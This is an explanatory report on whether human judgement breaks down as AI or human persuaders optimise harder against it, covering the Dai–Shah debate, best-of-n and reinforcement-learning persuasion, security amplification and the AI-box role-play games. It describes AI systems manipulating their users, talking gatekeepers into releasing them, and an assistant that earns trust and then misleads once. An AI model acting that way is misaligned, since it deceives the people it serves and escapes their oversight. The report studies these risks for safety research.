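# Does human judgement fail more as adversaries optimise harder against it?

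## What is claimed and what the terms mean

People have several defences against manipulation. They can reject a plausible argument because something feels off, or use explicit reasoning to resist a tempting gut feeling. They also sleep on decisions, ask friends, and discount what sellers say about their goods. These defences work against most persuaders people meet. AI safety researchers disagree about whether they would work against a persuader who searches much harder for ways past them. A comment thread from December 2018 sets out the disagreement briefly.

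In a post called "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", the AI safety writer Wei Dai compared human values with machine-learning systems such as image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Someone can alter a picture so that a classifier mistakes one object for another, even though a person may see no difference. Dai saw no reason to think that people lack weaknesses of this sort. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, which should let them notice when they are facing a trick. He expected quick, intuitive judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances but was not sure that slow ones would.

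Dai answered that intuition and reasoning do check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want to believe, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He wrote that the check may often stop human manipulators but "seems unlikely to hold up under heavier optimization power". He suggested cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where human persuaders had already got past it.

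Shah agreed, on balance, that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments could exist. But he argued that classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training data, whereas human reasoning has carried over to circumstances far from those in which it evolved. In the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of research in the field, he called Dai's problems real and neglected, and hoped that training would rid the people who supervise AI systems of such weaknesses. The two men largely agreed that bad inputs exist, but differed on how common they are and how far explicit reasoning protects people from them.

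### Optimisation pressure

Dai's "optimization power" needs to be defined as something that someone could try to measure. This report uses "optimisation pressure" to mean how much search, feedback and training a persuader puts into finding what changes a target's belief or decision. The persuader can be a person or a system, and the target is a person.

Suppose a salesman of extended warranties starts with whatever pitch comes to mind. On his first day there is almost no optimisation pressure. After a thousand customers, he has dropped the lines that lost sales and kept the ones that won them, perhaps without knowing why they work. Some may work because they tell customers something true and useful, and others because they hurry customers past the small print. His sales record doesn't show which are which.

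A machine can do the same thing with far more records. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A reward model predicts how people will respond to a message. Developers use it to choose another model's messages or to train that model, because testing every message on people would cost too much. This one predicted how far each reply would shift the target's belief. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, a method called best-of-n search. With open-source models, the method added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect, which is the average change in stated agreement compared with a control group.

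Reinforcement learning goes further than picking from a list because it changes the system that writes the messages. It rewards messages for the outcome they produce, here a change in the target's belief or approval, and makes similar messages more likely. After many rounds, the system may write messages it would hardly ever have produced at the start.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the amount of search using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far a system's choice of outputs has moved from its starting behaviour. For best-of-n search the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 1.6 for 12 candidates to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, the largest search they ran. They warn against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n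 search for a similar gain. "Twice the pressure" therefore has a clear meaning only within one method.

Search also helps little without feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on a system's gain that grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where K is the divergence the system may use and M is the number of recorded comparisons showing which of two answers the judge preferred. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. A salesman who has watched only ten customers gains little by inventing a million pitches, because he can't tell which ones are good. The experiments supporting the formula used a large reward model as the judge, so applying it to human targets is a guess.

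Gao and colleagues studied a different problem, one close to Dai's worry. They had a system search hard against a reward model that imperfectly copied the true judge, which in their experiment was a larger reward model. The system's score from the copy kept rising, while its score from the true judge rose and then fell. Dai in effect replaces the copy with a person. The person's approval keeps rising with the search, but the approval they would give with full information stops rising. A persuader who relies on a reward model has a milder version of this problem, because a hard enough search may find messages that score well with the reward model but don't persuade real people.

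### Three readings of the claim

A safeguard is anything that stops a persuader from misleading a target, such as a habit of mind, a skill, a warning or a procedure. A failure of judgement occurs when a target accepts something false or harmful that they would reject if fully informed. An adversarial input is a message, image or situation that someone chose because it makes the target judge wrongly. The claim is that failures of judgement increase as optimisation pressure rises. This can be read in several ways, and evidence for one reading may have no bearing on the others.

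The claim may mean only that familiar errors become more frequent. People already fall for false urgency, invented experts and flattery, and a persuader who works harder will time these tactics better. An experimenter could test this by keeping the questions and the kind of target the same, raising the pressure, and counting how many false answers people accept. A rise would support this reading if the errors were ones that casual persuaders also produce. A flat count would be evidence against it, at least over the range of pressure tested.

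A stronger reading is that harder optimisation exposes a new kind of error, one that casual persuaders do not produce in anybody. This is the human counterpart of the doctored picture. Harder search does not change the target, so the weakness must have been there already, but nobody had sent the message that exposes it. Dai leaned towards this reading. He had stopped thinking of human errors as similar to software bugs in rare cases, and had come to think that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and often behave badly outside it. Evidence for this reading would be a message, found by search, that careful people accept even when they have time and no wish to believe it, and whose success no known bias would have predicted. One solid example would show that such errors exist, while a failed search would show less, since a longer one might succeed.

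The claim may also be that a safeguard removes a smaller share of errors as the pressure rises. This is what Dai's remark about intuition and reasoning literally means. Testing it requires two groups at each level of pressure, one with the safeguard and one without. The invented figures below, for a warning about false claims, show why.

| Persuader | False claims accepted without the warning | False claims accepted with it | Share of errors removed |
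|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 20 in 100 | 10 in 100 | half |
| Harder-working, warning as good as before | 40 in 100 | 20 in 100 | half |
| Harder-working, warning weakened | 40 in 100 | 36 in 100 | a tenth |

In the middle row, people make twice as many errors as they did with the casual persuader, but the warning is just as effective. If a study reports only that errors increase, readers cannot tell whether its result matches the middle row or the bottom one. The result may also depend on whether the persuader knows about the warning and changes method to get around it.

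### Persuasion and error

All three readings concern error, but most persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion or behaviour, which can be large without any failure of judgement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI systems more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The donors might not otherwise have given, but nothing in the result suggests that they would reverse their decision if fully informed. Both Hackenburg studies also used political stances, which people can change for good reasons and which have no established correct answers.

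The 2025 experiments give some cause for concern, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But a target may believe a false statistic and still reach the view she would hold if she knew everything, so the number of false claims is at best a warning sign that judgement has failed.

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Some participants took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person with a cash incentive or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

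| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude moved people further in both directions than the human persuaders did, but only the right-hand column counts as evidence of failure. Averaging the two columns would hide the harm both did, because the average is 70.2% for the human persuaders, the same as for people working alone, and about 69% for Claude.

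Counting only false beliefs creates a different distortion. A person may accept a falsehood because she cannot tell it from the truth, or because she accepts most of what she hears. A warning that makes her distrust everything would look very effective by this measure, even though she would also lose many true beliefs. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend measuring how well people tell true content from false.

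Manipulation is also distinct from failure of judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and a person's autonomy, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny. Failure of judgement depends on the conclusion the target reaches. An honest persuader with bad evidence can therefore cause a failure of judgement, and manipulation may not cause one if the claim being promoted happens to be true.

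The definition is harder to apply to questions of value. One commenter under Dai's post asked how a person's values could be wrong by that person's own standard, and Dai admitted that he had no formal answer. Asking what the target would reject if fully informed makes the question more definite, but no experimenter can give someone full information about how to live. The measurable part of the dispute is therefore mostly about facts and choices whose harm is clear afterwards.

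### Average case and worst case

A persuasive effect is an average across people. On a 100-point scale, a shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in ten swung from total disagreement to total agreement and the rest didn't move. The average may be what matters in an election, but it is little help in judging the risk when a single person can approve a large payment or release a dangerous system. In the quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, people went along with Claude on about two thirds of the questions on average, but individual rates ranged from 10% to 100%. A persuader who can choose whom to approach will choose people who are easier to persuade than average.

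The persuader can choose among messages as well. Suppose that one misleading message in ten gets past intuition, and one in ten gets past explicit reasoning. If their failures are unrelated, only one message in a hundred gets past both, which is good protection against someone who sends whatever comes to mind. But if the persuader can tell in advance which messages will work, the chance of finding at least one that gets through is 63% with a hundred candidates and almost certain with a thousand, even though the average message is no more dangerous than before. If only one message in a million got past both checks, a thousand candidates would give the persuader a chance of about one in a thousand.

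Much therefore depends on how rare the bad messages are, how well the persuader can recognise one without trying it on the target, and whether the two checks really do fail independently. Dai asked whether anyone had tried cross-checking different kinds of system in machine learning. Shah replied that doctored images that fool one neural network tend to fool others with a different design, so combining networks mostly does not help. Those results cannot show whether intuition and reasoning share blind spots to the same degree, which would have to be tested in people.

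High average skill also does not guarantee good performance in the worst case. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems could remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs. This is a conjecture about machines, but if it is right, a person's good record against ordinary persuaders would be weak evidence of how they would do against an exceptional one.

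### The three main views

Dai holds that human safeguards fail once a persuader is strong enough, a worry that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also worked on. A second view is that persuasion has a limit, because extra effort has diminishing returns on people who reason explicitly and already have their own views. A third view is that the rules of the exchange determine the outcome, including how much time the target has, who else may speak, and how much text the persuader may deliver.

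## The view that human safeguards give way to a strong enough persuader

Dai argues that people's gut feelings formed in a narrow range of situations and cannot be trusted outside it. Someone who has spent her life among other people can often tell when a friend is lying, but she has had no practice with a machine that has read every message she ever sent, and nothing has corrected the mistakes she would make with it. Dai expects judgement outside the familiar range to be close to random, so he expects people to judge badly in a great many situations.

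That would do little harm if nobody sent messages from outside the range, and most persuaders rarely do, because they reuse what has worked on other people. But a persuader who searches widely and keeps whatever moves the target most will leave the range as soon as something outside it works better. Dai pointed out that this persuader need not mean any harm. An AI system that tries to learn what its user wants by making suggestions and recording which ones she likes is also searching for whatever she will approve of. It may end up with suggestions that she approves of for no reason she would endorse.

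The last step is Dai's point that intuition and reasoning sometimes make the same mistakes. If each misses one message in ten, and half the messages that fool intuition also fool reasoning, one message in twenty gets past both. If their failures were unrelated, only one in a hundred would.

Dai also thinks that attack is easier than defence. A persuader can measure success directly, by checking whether the target now believes the claim. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and Dai sees no clear way to do that. Refusing all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop the person from learning from anyone else. People who feel certain of their values can accept that loss and have their AI systems block anything that might change those values, but people who still want to think about their values cannot.

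The weakest step in Dai's argument is the move from "unfamiliar" to "close to random". Shah directly challenges it by pointing out that reasoning has carried over to unfamiliar settings, and Dai's view of how large the safe region is rests on intuition rather than measurement. Christiano agreed with Dai that some inputs make people behave badly and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. But he asked what the comparison with machine learning added beyond these points, since the remedies available for people looked quite different.

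A result from the board game Go bears on Shah's hope that slow reasoning will catch what intuition misses. KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, quickly estimates each position with a neural network and then looks ahead through possible continuations. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a rival program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, despite being trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Looking further ahead made KataGo harder to beat this way, but the attack still worked at up to 10 million steps of search per move. In this program, at least, slow checking reduced the weakness but did not remove it. However, the rival had practised against KataGo itself, and no persuader gets that much practice against one person.

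### Whether instinct or reflection is the safer check

Dai listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. The commenter cousin_it argued that Dai had this backwards, because reflection can lead anywhere and instinct holds it back. As an example, cousin_it described someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a class of people, but whose gut tells him that killing so many people is wrong.

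Dai answered with a different case, in which a player discovers that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she switch it off? Does it matter whether she saves it first, or whether she ever means to resume it? If two identical copies are running, may she stop one? Dai doubted that anyone should trust their intuitions on such questions. He also didn't think leaving everything running was a safe default, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

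Each of them chose an example that suited his side. People's instincts about killing have a long record, while their instincts about copies of simulated creatures have none. Dai conceded that reflection often goes wrong, and he later suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other. But a persuader can steer the conversation to a question on which the target has no useful instincts, which leaves her only her reasoning to resist a clever argument. Cousin_it's check still works when the conclusion is repellent, however strange the argument, but it helps much less when the conclusion sounds harmless, as with a small change to a computer's access settings.

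### What a longer search can find

Christiano's version of the worry is easier to quantify. He accepts that any human judge will behave badly on some inputs, because of trickery, threats, faults in the software that collects the judgement, or something stranger. He measures a judge's security by how hard it is to find such an input, which he thinks is more meaningful than the share of random inputs that are bad. If finding a bad input takes enough work, people will never meet one in practice.

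The simplest search is to try messages at random. If each has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n messages works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When one message in a million works, that chance is 0.00001 after ten tries, 0.63 after a million, and 0.95 after three million. A safeguard can therefore hold throughout ordinary life and still fail against a long search, even though the target has not changed. The safeguard would have to make successful messages 100,000 times rarer, or one in a hundred billion, to bring the chance back down to 0.00001 against a million tries.

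Real persuaders don't search at random, and feedback on partial success can greatly shorten their search. A thief facing a lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, may have to try ten billion combinations if he learns only whether the lock has opened. If each dial clicks at the right number, he needs at most a hundred tries. Persuasion may sometimes work like the lock that clicks, because a target who hesitates or asks a friendlier question reveals that the last message helped. If a message has no effect until every part of it is right, the persuader gets no such feedback and may have to try every combination.

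### Large errors and heavy tails

So far a message has either worked or failed, but errors also vary in size. Let a message's error be how much higher the target rates it than she would if fully informed. A persuader who drafts n messages and can recognise the most overrated one gets the largest of n errors. How fast this largest error grows with n depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

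Large errors become rare very quickly on a bell curve, but much more slowly in a heavy-tailed distribution. Earthquakes and insurance losses follow the heavy-tailed pattern, where one event can outweigh thousands of others. The table gives the expected largest error for each distribution, in standard deviations above the average error. The heavy-tailed column assumes the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, so doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer.

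| Messages drafted | Largest error on a bell curve | Largest error with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

The two columns are almost the same at ten messages, so a small experiment could easily miss the difference, but they are far apart by a million. Suppose a manager will approve a fraudulent payment only if she overrates the case for it by at least five standard deviations. About one message in 3.5 million would make her do so under the bell curve, compared with about one in 200 under the heavy tail.

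The shape of the tail also affects Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses when this becomes a serious problem for AI systems trained on a reward, which it treats as true value plus error. If the error is light-tailed, as on a bell curve, and unrelated to the true value, optimising harder keeps raising the true value too. If the error is heavy-tailed, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward while producing nothing more valuable than before training, just by making a few wildly overrated outputs slightly more likely. This barely changes its overall behaviour, so limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its original behaviour does not prevent it.

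The light-tailed case is less alarming than it may sound, because a persuader who searches through more messages finds better arguments, although the target also overrates them more. Suppose that a message's true merit and the target's error about it follow separate bell curves of equal width, and that the persuader sends the message with the highest total. On average, the best of ten messages has 1.1 standard deviations of merit and 1.1 of error, while the best of a thousand has 2.3 of each. This is reassuring only if the persuader is willing to argue for whatever is true. A persuader committed to a false conclusion has much less merit to find, so most of the search goes into making the error larger.

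Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that later sources of reward might differ. In people, error in a stated belief cannot have a heavy tail when it is measured on a 100-point agreement scale, because the scale is bounded. The damage someone does by acting on a false belief has no such bound, so a heavy tail is more plausible there.

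### The need for a stand-in

These calculations all assume that the persuader can recognise a successful message before sending it. The persuader can't try every message on the target, because reading a million messages at thirty seconds each would take her about four years of full-time work, and she would grow suspicious long before finishing. The persuader therefore has to test messages on a stand-in, such as a reward model, a group of similar people, or a language model that imitates the target. Dai's argument omits this step, though much of its strength depends on it.

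Suppose again that one message in a million works on the target. The stand-in always recognises such a message, but it also wrongly approves one in a thousand of the others. A million drafts will yield, on average, one approved message that works and a thousand that don't, and the persuader can't tell them apart. The one he sends therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of working, which is a thousand times better than a random message but still far below 0.63. Drafting a billion messages would not improve the odds, because the proportion of approved messages that work would stay the same. To do better, he would need a more accurate stand-in or more than one attempt on the target.

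*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* classifies attackers of machine-learning systems by their access to the target. Some know only in general terms how it works, some can query it, and some can read its internal workings. A persuader facing a person usually has the first kind of access, or part of the second. The same article suggests that people may have adversarial inputs too, and that these are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain the way they can a program. On this account, people seem robust partly because attackers know little about how they work, and better models of people would erode that robustness.

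Human safeguards would weaken faster if different minds shared the same flaws. The attack on KataGo also worked on two other Go programs, and Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that images doctored to fool image models also affect people. But images are very different from arguments, and an attack that transfers may be much weaker against its new target.

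### Splitting the question so that nobody sees the attack

Christiano wanted to use human judgement to train AI systems, but he saw that a system trained to imitate people, or to win their approval, would inherit their weaknesses. Searching hard for approval would then lead the system to cases where people approve of the wrong things. In 2016 he proposed a defence called "security amplification", which means making such cases harder to find.

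Adding more judges of the same kind would not help, because ten copies of one person will all fall for the same clever argument. Christiano instead proposed dividing the question among a group so that no member sees enough of it to be misled, a procedure he called meta-execution. If the question is whether the Spanish flu helped cause the Great Depression, one member might receive only "When did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for something another member can look up. Other members would combine the answers, also without seeing the whole question.

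To say when this helps, Christiano defined the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person choosing questions at random would pick Q. In base 2, a one-in-a-million question has a complexity of about 20 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of random tries needed to find it. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that makes one person behave badly, and k_0 the level below which questions are too simple to split. If k_A is greater than k_0, the group can break any dangerous question into pieces with complexity below k_A, which are all safe. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Building groups out of groups repeats the gain, until the simplest attack is too complex for anyone to find.

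The argument requires that every question above k_0 break into strictly simpler pieces, and that the simplest pieces all be safe. Christiano showed that the first condition holds when a piece could have come from many different questions. If each question splits into 16 pieces, a piece must leave out about 5 bits, so that someone holding it would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. On the second condition, he was fairly comfortable assuming that a careful and well-briefed judge would meet no attack in 10⁸ random questions (27 bits) and uncomfortable assuming it for 10³⁰ (100 bits), but did not know where between them attacks would begin. He also guessed that even a little selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would reduce the defence by 3 to 10 bits.

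The scheme also requires the group to behave well whenever its members do, which is far from obvious. Christiano gave an example in which one member works out what the user values, and another is asked which action is best by those values. Both answer sensibly, but together they may produce a plan that keeps the user from interfering, because interference would lower its score by those values. A later commenter compared the scheme to a bureaucracy of well-behaved officials, which may not behave well as a whole.

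Dai raised a different objection, arguing that people need to see a whole request to understand it and sense what would be helpful. He compared this to translation, where much of what a translator knows comes to her only when she reads the whole sentence. If the request is cut into small pieces, the group takes it too literally and doesn't notice what it has misunderstood. Christiano accepted that the group would lose abilities, but hoped it could recover them from dictionaries, experts and other outside sources. Dai replied that the same dilemma applies to an outside expert, who may be misled by a large piece of the problem but unable to apply what they know to a small one.

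The hardest case for the scheme is an argument that stays convincing under inspection. A person finds the argument convincing, then finds a summary of how she evaluated it convincing too, and so on at every level. If a false argument like this exists, repeated splitting can never make attacks harder to find than that argument. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example. He also wondered whether such an argument should count as a trick, since it would have passed every test the person endorses. Someone who worries about confident, coherent ideologies may find examples easier to imagine, although followers of an ideology seldom examine each step of their reasoning as his procedure requires.

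Christiano later added a note to the proposal saying that he still found the general approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. His proposal therefore gives a way to measure how secure a judge is, but no working method for making one more secure.

### The AI-box games

The best-known attempt to test human resistance directly is a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, began in 2002. People had told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it on an isolated computer and spoke to it only by text. He replied that it would persuade them to release it. In each game, he played the AI in a private text chat, and a sceptic played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They had to talk for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let him out, though they would have received $10 in the first game and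 $20 in the second for refusing.

Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after those two games. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release obtained by a trick of wording does not count. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including simply refusing to release the AI, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper proposes to test something the AI has handed over, the AI player decides how the test turns out. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. He chose secrecy because he expected sceptics to read a transcript and insist that they would have held out.

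He played three more games after people began offering thousands of dollars in stakes. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped. Winning three games out of five against people who had resolved to say no would be remarkable, but five games are too few to estimate the underlying rate well. Even if they were a random sample, which they weren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. One reader noticed that both losses came in games with large stakes and suggested that gatekeepers resist better when they have something to lose. The win against Carl Shulman counts against this, since it also involved large stakes.

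Other players have had mixed results. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes starting the game certain that losing was impossible, then giving in to a housemate after about four hours. No money was at stake. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage won one game as gatekeeper and another as the AI. The AI player in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* lost to an anonymous gatekeeper, who found the game uninteresting.

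Readers of these accounts have raised objections that are hard to answer. Nobody but the players can check what happened in the games. Some players know each other, and a gatekeeper may give in because it is only a game, or because releasing the AI would make people take AI safety more seriously. A gatekeeper who wins easily has little reason to write about it, and at least one said he had never reported his win. In reply to Datawitch's account, one reader offered to act as gatekeeper at ten to one, staking at least $10,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

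The rules also remove some safeguards that people would have in real life. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told that the week has passed, and gatekeepers are not allowed to talk to real friends. A release is also not clearly a failure of judgement, because the AI in the story may be friendly, and nobody could check whether a gatekeeper who decides that it is has made a mistake. At most, the games suggest that some people who feel sure they could never be persuaded are wrong. The persuader in each game was one person with a few hours to talk, so the games cannot show how much more often gatekeepers would fail against a harder search for persuasive arguments. One reader proposed that a trusted third party read the logs and publish only whether a bribe or a wish to help the cause had played a part, which would remove two of the doubts without revealing the private conversations.

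## The view that persuasion meets a ceiling

The rules of the AI-box games let a gatekeeper reject everything he hears, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people do something close to this in ordinary life. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argued that almost every attempt at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians or advertisers fails. He thinks people are harder to influence than they should be. If so, a persuader who doubled his effort would mostly just be refused more often.

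### How people check what they hear

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues (2010) proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. They compared these mechanisms to the way people walk down a crowded street. A pedestrian can trust strangers not to bump into her because she keeps track of where they are going, usually without noticing, and pays closer attention when one of them starts to stagger.

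Some of the checking concerns the source's competence and interests, since an informant is useful only if she knows the truth and wants to share it. Four-year-olds can already predict that a dishonest person will tell them something false. Adults adjust their trust to the situation, and don't trust even a loving brother's advice to fold when they are playing poker against him.

The rest of the checking concerns the message itself. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall some of what she already believes about its subject, so she may notice a contradiction with little extra effort. Suppose she thinks that Gil is a doctor, and her friend Lucy tells her that he is 22. She knows that doctors train for many years, so she has to doubt either what Lucy said or her own belief that Gil is a doctor. Her choice depends on how much she trusts Lucy and how sure she was about Gil's profession.

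People can still accept a claim that clashes with their beliefs if they trust the source or can follow a good argument for it. Without either, they keep their beliefs by default, Mercier told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in an interview in early 2024. He cited experiments in which people guess the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's guess. On average they move about a third of the way towards it, although moving halfway would make more sense if the other person knows as much as they do.

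Sperber and colleagues acknowledged that these checks depend on cues a persuader can fake. People are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old. They also judge a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, and these snap judgements correlate strongly (0.73) with those people make without a time limit.

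Checking for contradictions can even help a persuader. In one of the paper's examples, Barbara wants Andy to believe that their friend Steve has a girlfriend, but expects him to disagree if she says so outright. She mentions instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy accepts this, which makes her conclusion seem more natural. Barbara is being honest, but a dishonest persuader could choose true facts in the same way.

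A patient persuader can also earn trust before misusing it. Suppose an AI assistant has answered a thousand questions correctly. Its user has good reason to think it competent, but she cannot judge its interests as she would a relative's, because she doesn't know what its developers rewarded in training. To exploit her trust, it would need to mislead her only once. Having to be accurate nearly all the time limits how many false beliefs such a persuader can spread, but does little to protect a single large decision.

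### Why a confused target says no

In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier argues that listeners must gain from communication on average, or they would evolve to stop listening. Other apes accept very few signals, and an adult chimpanzee usually ignores a person who points at something useful. This account differs from the view that people began gullible and gradually added defences as liars improved. If that view were right, tiring or distracting a target would disable her newest defences and leave her open to anything, like a computer with outdated security software.

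Mercier compares openness to messages with diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, and won't touch them if they are lying on a flat surface. Rats and people will try almost anything that looks edible, so they have to be much more careful about what makes them ill. He argues that people likewise became more open to messages and better at checking them at the same time. A target who can no longer check messages properly falls back on the older habit of ignoring most of what she hears, and so becomes more stubborn.

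Refusing by default whatever they are unsure of would change the kind of mistake people make under pressure. A persuader who floods his target with claims, or keeps her awake until she can't think, makes her less sure of everything he says. With this default, she would believe fewer falsehoods but also reject more truths.

Mercier's main example comes from the Korean War, when Chinese and Korean captors starved and beat American prisoners and tried to convert them to communism. Only 23 of about 4,400 prisoners chose to go to China afterwards. Mercier suspects that none of the 23 had really changed his mind, because they had collaborated in the camps and feared courts-martial at home. The evidence behind the 1950s scare about subliminal advertising was even weaker, since the original experiments were fabricated and later ones found no meaningful effect.

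Sperber and colleagues point to experiments in which people did not automatically believe statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father". Earlier work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had suggested that people believe what they hear until they have time to reject it. Gilbert's team showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, told them whether each was true or false, and sometimes distracted them at that moment. Distracted participants later tended to remember false statements as true, but they had no reason to care what a Hopi word didn't mean.

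The prison camps are better evidence about force than about searching for persuasive messages. The captors wore their prisoners down, but they did not test thousands of messages and keep the best. A persuader who does this doesn't need to confuse his target. He can look for messages that pass her checks because they sound plausible, come from a source she trusts and include an argument she can follow. Mercier's default protects a target who is unsure, but this persuader is trying to make her feel sure.

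Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, raised the related objection that people's tastes once guided them to healthy food, but thousands of food scientists have since worked on snacks that exploit those tastes. This is a real case of heavy optimisation against human judgement. Mercier replied that the damage is smaller than one might expect, since even most overweight people exceed the calories they need by only 10% or so. If that rough figure, given in conversation, is right, it supports his claim that the average error stays small, but a small error repeated every day can still make someone ill.

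### Reasoning in unfamiliar territory

Shah's hope that explicit reasoning will hold up in unfamiliar settings does not depend on inherited caution. People can solve problems in tax law and orbital mechanics, and they find many of their mistakes by rechecking the steps.

Mercier gives an extreme example. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others spent years trying to build simple logical foundations for mathematics. Kurt Gödel then proved that this could not be done, and according to Mercier, they saw that he was right and gave up at once. The history was probably less tidy, but mathematicians did come to accept a very abstract argument that went against their hopes.

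But this example shows people accepting a good argument, whereas the dispute is about whether they would reject a bad one that someone had worked hard to improve. Shah's hope requires that true conclusions be easier to argue for than false ones. Liu and colleagues' quiz gives a rough measure of that advantage. Claude's arguments for right answers removed about 41% of the errors people made alone, while its arguments for wrong answers removed about 22% of the correct answers they would have given alone. By this measure, the advantage was about two to one for Claude and about 2.4 to one for the human persuaders, who moved people less. The difference between these ratios is too small to show that the advantage shrinks as persuaders get stronger, but both Claude and the humans also moved some people to wrong answers.

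A proof also differs from most arguments in that readers can check every step themselves. An argument about a medicine or an election depends on facts that the listener has to take from someone else. Careful reasoning will not help her much if a persuader has chosen or invented those facts.

### Few words and little knowledge

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, so his confidence cannot come from a shortage of messages, although nearly all of them are nonsense. He may mean that no such string would make him do it, which nobody can check, or that nobody could find one that would.

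The second claim is easier to defend. A persuader sees what a target says and does, but very little of what is happening in her brain. Two computers can show identical screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack designed for one will usually fail on the other. Better information might not help for long either, if small unmeasured differences in the brain soon ruin a forecast, as they do with the weather. Simulating a brain in enough detail might also take more computing power than any persuader could get.

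Experiments on rats show how much access precise control of a brain may require. Researchers can trigger a seizure by making certain neurons sensitive to light and shining light on the exposed brain. So a signal from outside can produce a particular brain state, but only after surgery, and a seizure is much simpler to produce than a purposeful action.

These arguments are stronger against exact control than against influence. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next January still knows that January will be colder than July. Similarly, a persuader can achieve a good deal just by knowing that lonely people welcome company and busy people skim.

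One sceptic of superhuman persuasion has sorted persuasive power into levels, which makes it easier to see where the ceiling might be.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best salesman at the local car dealership |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and give followers new aims in life |
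| 4a. Charismatic leader for everyone | Do this with a great many people at once, with a different approach for each |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Make people do some things they never normally would, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of |

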